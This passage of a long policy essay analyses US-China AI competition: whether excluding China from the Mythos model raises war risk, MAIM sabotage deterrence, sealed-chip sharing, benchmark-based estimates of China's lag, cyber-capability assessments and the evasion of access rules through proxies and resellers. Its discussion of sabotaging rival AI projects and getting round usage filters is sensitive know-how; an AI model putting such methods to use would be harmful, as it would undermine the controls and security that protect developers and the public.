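Other evidence against a Chinese deficit in AI is suggestive at best. *The Real AI Race*, a commentator's article in Gradient Flow, says that many Chinese hospitals integrated DeepSeek's models within weeks of their release in January 2025. It also cites an IBM survey in which half of large Chinese companies were already using AI, compared with a third of American ones. That survey predates the DeepSeek release and relies on companies' own reports. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even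 with chip controls*, an opinion piece in *Fortune* (December 2026), told Congress that American businesses were adopting AI more slowly than China. Ding's case for a deficit is fairly strong for cloud computing and business software, but doubtful for AI.

China and the United States also apply AI to different work. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a study of AI developers that the American research organisation RAND published in August 2026. American developers concentrate more on software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese ones on robotics, manufacturing, transport and energy. The study covers companies that develop AI, so it doesn't show how many factories use their products. If many do, China could gain an industrial advantage like the one electric factories gave to countries at war, without having the best language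 model.

A short delay in getting the best model should make little difference to China's economy, whether or not China has a diffusion deficit. If China adopts AI slowly, it can't make full use of the best model anyway, and if it adopts AI quickly, it can get much of the benefit from a slightly weaker one.

Evidence on military use is thinner. Ding thinks the US military probably leads the world in getting private technology firms to help it adopt cloud computing. His forthcoming paper finds that China's army and industry share technology, facilities and staff much less efficiently than their American counterparts do. He also thinks people have exaggerated how far AI has spread in drones. Even so, an armed service can adopt narrow applications, such as Russia's AI-guided drones and the American use of Mythos for hacking, without reorganising. Of these two, only hacking gives a state an immediate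 military reason to want the best model, because the drones don't need a frontier model.

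## The case that exclusion makes conflict more likely

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues that peace depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about AI that could do most kinds of important work at least as well as people. Even if Ding is right that AI changes national power over decades, and China and Russia therefore have little reason to fight over who has the best model this year, their leaders may not share his view. Exclusion could lead to conflict by making each side's precautions look like preparations for an attack, or by convincing a state that it will grow weaker.

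### Protection that looks like a threat

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to make itself safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind, even if neither side wants a war. The political scientist James Fearon gives an example in Kreps and colleagues' collection. Russian worries about American missile defence, and about the US withdrawal from the treaty that limited it, seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

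Mythos creates a similar problem because finding flaws is useful for both defence and attack, and Beijing cannot tell which use Americans intend. If China built the equivalent of Mythos that Zhou Hongyi wants, Washington would face the same uncertainty and have another reason to protect its lead.

States can reduce a security dilemma by choosing plainly defensive weapons or by inspecting each other's arsenals. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, doubt that inspection can work for AI. Its military and civilian uses are often identical, and an inspector who could tell them apart would learn a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This might help with drones but would do little about a model that a bank and an intelligence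 agency can both use through the cloud.

Exclusion also forces a state to guess how capable its rivals' AI is. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell. Chinese engineers cannot run their own tests on Mythos, although they can learn a good deal from Anthropic's technical report and the British trials.

### Why a weakening state may fight

The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that know their relative strength should usually prefer a bargain. Fearon (1995) described one reason they may fail to reach one, and Powell (2006) developed the argument. A state that is gaining strength can promise to treat the other well, but nobody can make it keep the promise later. The weakening state may therefore fight while its chances are still good. Political scientists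 call this a commitment problem. As Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*, Powell showed that it can cause war even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

In a hypothetical example, a declining state and its rising rival both want a prize worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's. Owning the prize forever is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A conflict would settle ownership permanently and do each side one-time damage worth 1. If the declining state has a 45% chance of winning now, fighting is worth 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5 to it.

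If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 25% next year, fighting then would be worth only 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the rival could keep the peace by offering just that much. The most the declining state could get from peace is the whole prize this year and a settlement worth 1.5 next year, or 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35. This is less than the 3.5 it expects from fighting now, so it fights. If its chance will fall only to 40%, peace can be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.7, so it waits. It fights now if its chance will fall below a threshold of just under 38%.

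Both states would do better with a permanent split than by fighting. If the declining state received 0.4 a year forever, it would have 4 instead of the 3.5 it could expect from fighting, and its rival would have 6 instead of 4.5. But the declining state knows that next year its rival could keep the peace by handing over only 0.15 a year.

The example assumes that both sides know the odds, that the shift in power is certain and permanent, and that the winner takes everything. It also assumes that the rival can hand over no more than this year's prize in advance. It leaves out allies, domestic politics and the possibility that a state's survival is at stake.

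Two changes to these assumptions, both important for AI, can remove the incentive to fight. First, the declining state may see only a one-in-three chance that its odds of winning will fall to 25%, and otherwise expect them to stay at 45%. Peace can then be worth 3.55 to it, so it waits. Second, if each side would lose more than 10 in a conflict, as it might in a nuclear war, neither gains by fighting for the prize at any odds.

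### What a decisive advantage would require

Theorists who fear a war over AI worry about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. This would be a much larger shift than a delay of some months. In the usual scenario, AI takes over most AI research, and a small lead quickly grows into a large one. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" to mean threatening another country's survival with such an advantage. A government that expected this might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

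In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a US race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states care most about survival, then America's rivals have a strong reason to stop the United States by force. Katzke and Futerman therefore see a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

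Their argument applies only partly to Anthropic's case for exclusion, because a lead of 12 to 24 months is not necessarily decisive in this sense. But Anthropic also expects the country with more computing power to pull further ahead as models take over research, and Beijing has more reason to fear a growing lead the more it benefits Washington.

Fearon, who described the commitment problem, doubts that AI will create one this large between nuclear powers. To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would need to disarm its enemy in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. A defence would have to stop decoys, missiles that change course, and bombs smuggled into cities.

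Fearon compares past wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unattractive to the United States. China and Russia have far larger arsenals, so falling behind in AI should not leave either open to conquest.

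Fearon's argument applies more strongly to a nuclear state's survival than to its other interests. He accepts that AI could help an army seize or defend marginal territory, and that a state able to disable its enemy's command systems might gain a large but brief advantage. That could matter in a war over Taiwan. He also expects states to respond to any threat to their nuclear forces with new weapons, which would bring their own risks. Hacking might instead make conflict less likely, because a government that suspects intruders in its own systems has less confidence that an attack it launches will go to plan.

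### Deterrence by sabotage

Some theorists want to use the fear of a decisive advantage to keep the peace. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, described "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Under MAIM, states watch each other's most advanced AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that seems about to let AI systems design their own successors without human help. They would begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. A state that expects this response has less reason to seek dominance.

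MAIM would stop a project before it succeeded, whereas mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, threatens punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think sabotage is feasible because leading projects need data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most AI companies have weak security. They also want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals take alarm, and add inspections over time.

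Critics object that nobody would know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress has no clear line comparable to a nuclear attack. A country could add computing power gradually, without giving its rivals an obvious moment to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. No enemy has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly what attack would bring a military response. Mild sabotage could also show a rival where the line is. However, the power grid is an easier case because everyone can see a blackout, while a government would need spies to learn of a breakthrough inside a laboratory.

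Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a determined rival to spend money on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. David Abecassis fears that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja think most forecasts allow months or years.

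Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. If companies learned to resist hacking and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls that situation dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that MAIM can be stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Those conditions conflict with the American case for exclusion, because a laboratory has to keep foreign spies out to keep its lead. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with extinction risks from AI, concludes that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

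In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and if it does that, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that China sabotages the projects and the United States backs down, and about a 17% chance that China sabotages them and the United States does not back down, which is the most dangerous outcome. These are one researcher's judgements about a technology that may develop quite differently, but they show that even someone who takes MAIM seriously doesn't expect it to keep the peace reliably.

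Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot compete. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, suggesting that a country like Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. This seems unlikely while Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and Chinese models to build on.

Other researchers want to make attacks less tempting without threatening sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with restraint on both sides.

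### Showing restraint

The leading state may have a stronger motive to attack than the state it excludes. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider war over advanced AI unlikely, but think a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's.

The earlier example helps to explain why. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls to 25% for one year and then returns to 45%. If its rival leaves it alone, waiting can be worth about 3.8 to the declining state even if it gets nothing in the weak year, so it doesn't fight. But during that year the rival has a 75% chance of winning and knows its advantage is about to disappear. Fighting is worth 6.5 to the rival, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. A state can therefore wait out a temporary weakness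 only if it trusts the leader not to exploit it, or if war would do the leader too much harm.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could earn such trust. One obstacle is that a penalty large enough to restrain a government today may mean little to a government that dominates the world. Leaders also change, and power may change the aims of those who stay. Spending money to show good intentions does not help, because a government that planned to trample its rivals would spend as much to avoid an early attack. A promise is convincing only if breaking it would hurt the government more than dominance would benefit it. Public promises probably fail this test, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to Beijing, and a dominant United States could ignore foreign opinion.

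Some modest measures are possible now. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could tighten its oversight of secret weapons programmes, covert action and first strikes. Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. A rival would still worry, because a later government could reverse most of them.

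Patell and Guest also make stronger proposals, though they think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Washington could then lose access to its AI, as foreign users of American models can now. The United States could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or a switch that cuts power to important military data centres after an American first strike. A rival would still have to trust that nobody could fool the sensors and that the United States was not secretly building weapons without these limits.

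Hendrycks and Khoja think that states cannot trust any assurances from a rival about superintelligence. This claim is too strong if the state hearing the assurances is unsure what will happen. China's leaders may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. In the worked example, lowering the state's estimate of the chance of a collapse to one in three was enough to make it wait. Partial reassurance could therefore prevent a war even if complete reassurance is impossible.

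Anthropic cannot offer that reassurance by itself. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as part of American state power. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos would give them more reason to see it that way.

### A shared model in a sealed chip

Another way to reassure a rival is to let it use the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware for this purpose. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that checks and encrypts whatever goes in or out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys. An American company could send an encrypted model to such chips in China. The Chinese government could then run the model without the company being able to read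 its requests or take the model back, but it could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

This would be much better for Beijing than access through Anthropic's servers, because Washington could not switch the model off. It would relieve the fears of falling behind and of dependence, but do less to ease the fear of attack.

China would have good reasons to distrust the hardware. In *Part III* of the same project, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A flaw in a chip's physical protection could be even harder to find. They suggest that rival countries design the hardware together, or that each side supply its own processor for a chip that works only when both agree. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of devices. If they examined one in a thousand, this check would have only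 a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips.

Software updates are another reason for suspicion. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might stop working unless they receive an update every few months. This requirement could look to a foreign government much like the button Putin warned about, unless the design guaranteed that nobody could use an update to block the shared model. The American developer would also worry, because a thief might need to break into only one device to steal the weights.

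Sharing one model would not guarantee access to the next. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a promise to keep the balance of power from a promise to respect other states' sovereignty. The United States could keep the balance by sharing its best models, accepting limits on computing power, or giving China a veto over large training projects. It could respect China's sovereignty and still move far ahead if it did not threaten China's nuclear deterrent. A leading state would much prefer the sovereignty promise. A lagging state has reason to demand a balance of power early, because it may be too weak to bargain by the time a new danger appears. Better chips cannot solve this commitment problem if the two governments disagree about what to promise.

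Mythos would be especially hard to share. A copy that found flaws in Chinese banking software could also find flaws in American software, and safeguards that blocked attacks might also block some defensive work. The hardware may take several years to develop, and by then both countries will have much stronger models.

### Whether lacking Mythos is like expecting defeat

The commitment problem leads to war when a state expects a large and lasting fall in its power. Lacking Mythos does not look like such a fall. The United States may always have something better, but a country that stays about six months behind, as China was in cyber abilities with Kimi K3, has not lost for good. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, similarly argues that new weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that AI should spread faster because digital technology is easier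 to copy.

China may even prefer to come second in AI. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller suggests that Beijing might let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, steal or copy the results, and try to use them better than the Americans do. Beijing would then gain little by attacking American laboratories and would lose its source of new ideas.

Exclusion from Mythos alone leaves much of that plan intact, because China can still build its own models and spy on American ones. Anthropic's wider programme of chip controls, better security and a ban on distillation is designed to block the plan. If all three measures worked, China could no longer count on catching up. Delaney notes that a shortage of chips might keep China behind even if it stole the best model. The risk of conflict therefore comes much more from successfully holding China back in AI as a whole than from refusing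 to sell it Mythos.

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Japan's reserves were shrinking. A chip embargo puts less pressure on China, because the chips and models it already has keep working and its laboratories keep improving. China also has nuclear weapons, so it can protect its vital interests without starting a war.

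A limited attack is more likely than a war. Governments already hack each other regularly, and intelligence agencies would readily spy on a rival's AI companies. Sabotage that looks like a technical fault is also hard to punish, because the victim may not know who did it. If exclusion makes Beijing more anxious, it would probably respond first with more spying and perhaps some interference with the training of US models. Either could still escalate if Americans discovered it.

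These arguments are predictions, and public statements so far give them little support. In their reported remarks, Chinese officials have treated Mythos as a danger to infrastructure and exclusion as a reason for self-reliance. They have not said they expect permanent defeat or threatened American data centres. Putin has publicly doubted the value of owning the best AI, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a leader who thought one model could decide Russia's fate. But leaders would have reasons to hide a fear of permanent defeat or a plan for sabotage, so their silence is only weak evidence against either.

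Beijing has more cause for concern because of American statements such as McGuire's account of why Biden officials rejected joint control and Bessent's insistence on staying ahead. A Chinese planner who believed these statements and expected AI to speed up its own development would have reason to think China's position was about to get worse and would not recover.

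## How large the US lead is and whether it is growing

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary widely. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), puts the best open-weight models eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are private. Most of the better measurements from 2026 put the gap at four to seven months, and they show no steady trend. Russian models are years behind, so the contest is between the United States and China.

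The estimates differ partly because some measure the current gap in scores between US and Chinese models, while others measure the lag, which is the time China needs to reach a level that a US model has already reached. Nearly all the estimates compare only released models, although laboratories in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones.

### From points to months

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each AI model is, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 150. When the index began, five extra points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the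 tasks a model could complete, measured by the time a person would need.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before answering. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, and Claude Fable 5, the best American model released by then, scored 162.5. At that rate, the 5.2-point gap is equivalent to about 4.4 months.

The lag can also be measured by comparing release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the first US model to score higher than K3, on 5 March 2026, also 4.4 months before K3. The two methods don't always agree so closely. The table shows both measures for five Chinese models, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September.

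| Chinese model | Released | Score | Points behind the best released US model | Months behind, at 14 points a year | Months since a US model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
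| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

For spring 2026, converting the gap in points to months gives a longer lag than counting the months directly, because US progress had sped up. The best US score rose at about 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026. This faster progress probably also explains why Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models trailed closed ones by eight points but only four months, when eight points at the usual rate would take almost seven months. Counting the months directly is the better measure of lag because it doesn't assume a constant rate of progress.

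The results of both methods depend heavily on the day chosen. Three days after Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew from 7.6 points to 10.7. The day before K3 came out, the best Chinese model was still Qwen3.7-Max, and a US model had reached its level seven months earlier. The table measures each lag on the day of a Chinese release, when China looks closest to the US.

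The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7. US models first passed the bottom of that range seven months before K3 and the top less than three months before it, so the estimated US lead of 4.4 months could easily be three months or seven.

The last column suggests that the lag shrank from December 2025 to July 2026, but the row for DeepSeek-R1 is a reason not to assume that it will keep shrinking. China seemed closer in January 2025 than in July 2026. The exact figure for R1 is doubtful, because an earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering 2023 to the end of 2025, found no lag shorter than four months. The average lag was seven months and the longest was 14.

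### Why other tests disagree

A different index can give a very different lag for the same model. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open-weight model to the first proprietary model with the same score on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combined nine benchmarks in July 2026. The lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. The smallest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Epoch AI's index, a US model had reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's level eight and a half months earlier.

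Developers can also train their models to score highly on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks, about half the lag it found on eight private ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than other developers do. If so, its index understates the American lead.

Results that a developer selects are even weaker evidence. Moonshot's K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But on Epoch AI's index, K3 was level with Opus 4.8 and almost four points behind Sol.

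Many of these studies estimate the US lead by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. This worked well while Chinese companies released the weights of their best models, but Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed. If more Chinese companies do the same, the comparison will overstate the US lead.

Unreleased models are harder to account for. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, used Artificial Analysis's index to rank K3 third in the world behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but noted that the ranking left out Mythos. The omission is less important for comparing general ability, since Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, than for comparing hacking ability, which Fable 5's filters greatly restrict. A US laboratory may also use a model privately before outsiders can test it. If an American company did so for two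 months and a Chinese company released its equivalent at once, a comparison of release dates would understate the lag by two months.

### The lead in hacking

The best public evidence on hacking comes from a joint test of K3 by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They published their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, a week after the model came out.

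One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which a model must produce a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model can make partial progress by triggering a crash, then gaining control of the program's memory, then redirecting what the program does. The last step, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was the best open-weight model in June and scored 24%. But K3 did not reach the last step on any task, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

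The other part was the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the British institute had used to test Mythos Preview. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven.

K3's lag in these results depends on the measure. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that the institute reported in April for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early February, which suggests a lag of a little over five months. K3 first finished the whole attack only about three months after Mythos Preview did. But it had not caught up with the leading models on full code execution, the step that makes a flaw most dangerous. Froman and McGuire's figure of about six months is a fair summary of the assessment, but it doesn't show that K3 was furthest behind on this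 step.

The testers turned off the US models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between K3 and what an ordinary American customer can use. It is closer to the comparison that worries Beijing, since an intelligence agency might well get a model without those safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Because of how K3 was hosted, the testers could run only a few of their evaluations. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wide.

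*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British institute AISI, measures the lag over a longer period. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the four-months-older Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on the longer simulated attacks. The institute had found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski, who reviewed the joint assessment of K3, likewise call the remaining gap "real but narrowing".

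The institute warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. K3's failure to achieve full code execution suggests this caution was justified. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The methods differ, so this doesn't prove that the lag had grown since the summer, but it gives no sign of further narrowing.

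The Chinese models are somewhat more useful for hacking than their scores suggest, because they cost less to run and attackers can afford more attempts. The British institute estimates that one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Against a real network, though, failed attempts could alert the defenders.

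### After K3

The best Chinese result of late 2026 comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in late October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further training. The model nevertheless scored higher on the Intelligence Index than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in September.

Before K3.1 Pro, Chinese companies had spent two months releasing mostly smaller, cheaper models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagships. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) recalls that people in China had begun to ask whether their country's models were finished. 佘 reports that K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the index, and that Artificial Analysis expected the gap between the best open and closed models to fall from 12 points to 3.

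By early December the gap between K3.1 Pro and the top closed models on the same index had widened to 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). This is probably because Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models in November. EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of a proprietary US model within 93 days. Both can be true, since K3.1 Pro may have matched an older US model while remaining far behind the newest one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December, Sebastian Raschka ranks K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on a separate measure, the Progress Index.

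Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, according to the Epoch AI newsletter. That is about six points above the long-run trend and near the top of the range Epoch AI had thought likely for that date. K3.1 Pro would have to score 167 to be within seven points of it, almost ten points more than K3 scored three months earlier.

Bloomberg reported in mid-November that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Alibaba claims the model can rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the claim deserves little credence until outsiders publish comparable scores.

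China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot also deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. According to The Next Web, the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%. If these figures are right, Chinese models' hacking ability rose very quickly between July and October, and tests of the released model understate what Moonshot can build.

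Several forecasts put a Chinese equivalent of Mythos at around the end of 2026. McGuire said in July that China was staying six to eight months behind, and eight months after the announcement of Mythos Preview is early December. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a cofounder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have such a model before the end of the year. Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months covers all developers, not just Chinese ones, and runs from December 2026 to June 2027. K3.1 Pro may already match the first Mythos model in general ability. Its 81% does not show that it matches Mythos at hacking, because the joint assessment showed that a model can make real progress on exploits without completing one.

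### Chips point the other way

The argument that the American lead will grow depends mostly on computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans, which projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The analysis measures computing power by total processing performance, which combines the speed of a chip's calculations with their precision.

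The percentage would halve if Huawei's output stayed the same while Nvidia's doubled, so its fall doesn't mean that Huawei will make fewer chips. It also doesn't compare the two countries' supplies, because Nvidia sells chips around the world, China has other chip designers, and Chinese companies also use smuggled and rented American chips. In the US, Google and Amazon are producing more of their own chips. Company plans can also change, especially in China, where chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

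Anthropic also cites a forecast that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to American compute. The chip rule of November 2026 is one measure that tightens them, but its effect will depend on enforcement.

A compute ratio is also hard to convert into a time lag. Suppose the compute available to each country doubled every nine months. An elevenfold US advantage is about three and a half doublings, so China would have the compute that the United States had about 31 months earlier. If compute alone determined ability, Chinese models would be behind by the same amount of time.

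The measured lag is much shorter than that, perhaps partly because the present American advantage is smaller than elevenfold and because Chinese labs use foreign chips and distill American models. But countries also need their compute to serve customers, and a lab with fewer chips can devote a larger share of them to one important model. Good ideas also spread between countries. K3.1 Pro improved greatly through further training of an existing model, which suggests that Chinese labs can still make large gains with limited compute.

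Anthropic nevertheless expects the compute advantage to compound as AI takes over research. It says executives at leading Chinese labs also expect a compute shortage to put China further behind. Those executives know their own constraints well, but they may also want Washington to sell them chips. Anthropic's forecast is plausible for 2027 and later. The models released so far neither confirm it nor rule it out, because the lag shifts by several months with each major release, which could hide a slow trend for a year or more.

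### Measurements that would settle it

The quickest way to learn more about the US lead in hacking would be to give Mythos Preview, K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max the same tasks with the same budget, and count full code execution separately from partial progress. K3.1 Pro's weights have been public since 4 November, so the British and American institutes could test it on their own machines without the hosting problem they had with K3. They could also train the model further on cyberattacks to see how much of its hacking ability Moonshot removed. Qwen4-Max would be harder to test thoroughly without Alibaba's help.

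To measure the lag in general ability, researchers need private benchmarks that they run on both countries' models soon after release. They should report the average lag across every day of the year, which would be less sensitive to whether OpenAI or Moonshot had released a model the week before. American companies could help by publishing the date each model first reached its final level of ability inside the company. Chinese companies would have to do the same for a fair comparison, and neither group has much reason to.

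The claim about compute needs a different test, which is to estimate how much compute each leading Chinese model used, including on chips in other countries, and compare that with the compute used by American models of similar ability. If Anthropic is right, the average lag should start to lengthen in 2027 as Huawei falls further behind Nvidia and the November rule limits rentals. If the lag is still about six months at the end of that year, even though Chinese labs have had much less compute, the case for a growing American lead will be considerably weaker.

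## Whether access can be denied

The American lead will last longer if Chinese laboratories can use neither American models nor American chips. Four barriers limit their access: company rules on who may buy it, the restriction of the most dangerous models to selected partners, export orders on models, and chip controls. Outsiders have got past the company rules, partner restrictions and chip controls, and Washington withdrew its only export order on models after less than three weeks. The barriers still make American technology slower, more expensive or riskier to obtain, and the chip controls probably matter most.

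### Company rules

Anthropic refuses customers in China and Russia, and any firm majority-owned by companies there. OpenAI and Google have also left mainland China and Russia off their lists of supported locations. But if Anthropic is right that it is the only one that refuses Chinese-controlled firms incorporated abroad, a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary might be able to buy access to OpenAI's models, though not to Anthropic's.

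To enforce such rules, a company has to work out who is using each account. It can see where a connection seems to come from and who pays the bill. But a user in Shanghai can connect through a server in another country, and a reseller can buy access in its own name and pass it on.

Fable 5's filters check what a user asks, so a false identity doesn't help. Kyle Chan predicted that Chinese developers would find Fable 5 nearly useless for their own research, but this depends on the filters detecting questions about building frontier models. Much of the work in an AI laboratory, such as cleaning data or repairing server software, looks like any other programming, so a filter that blocked it would also block ordinary work by Anthropic's paying customers.

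### Copying a model through its answers

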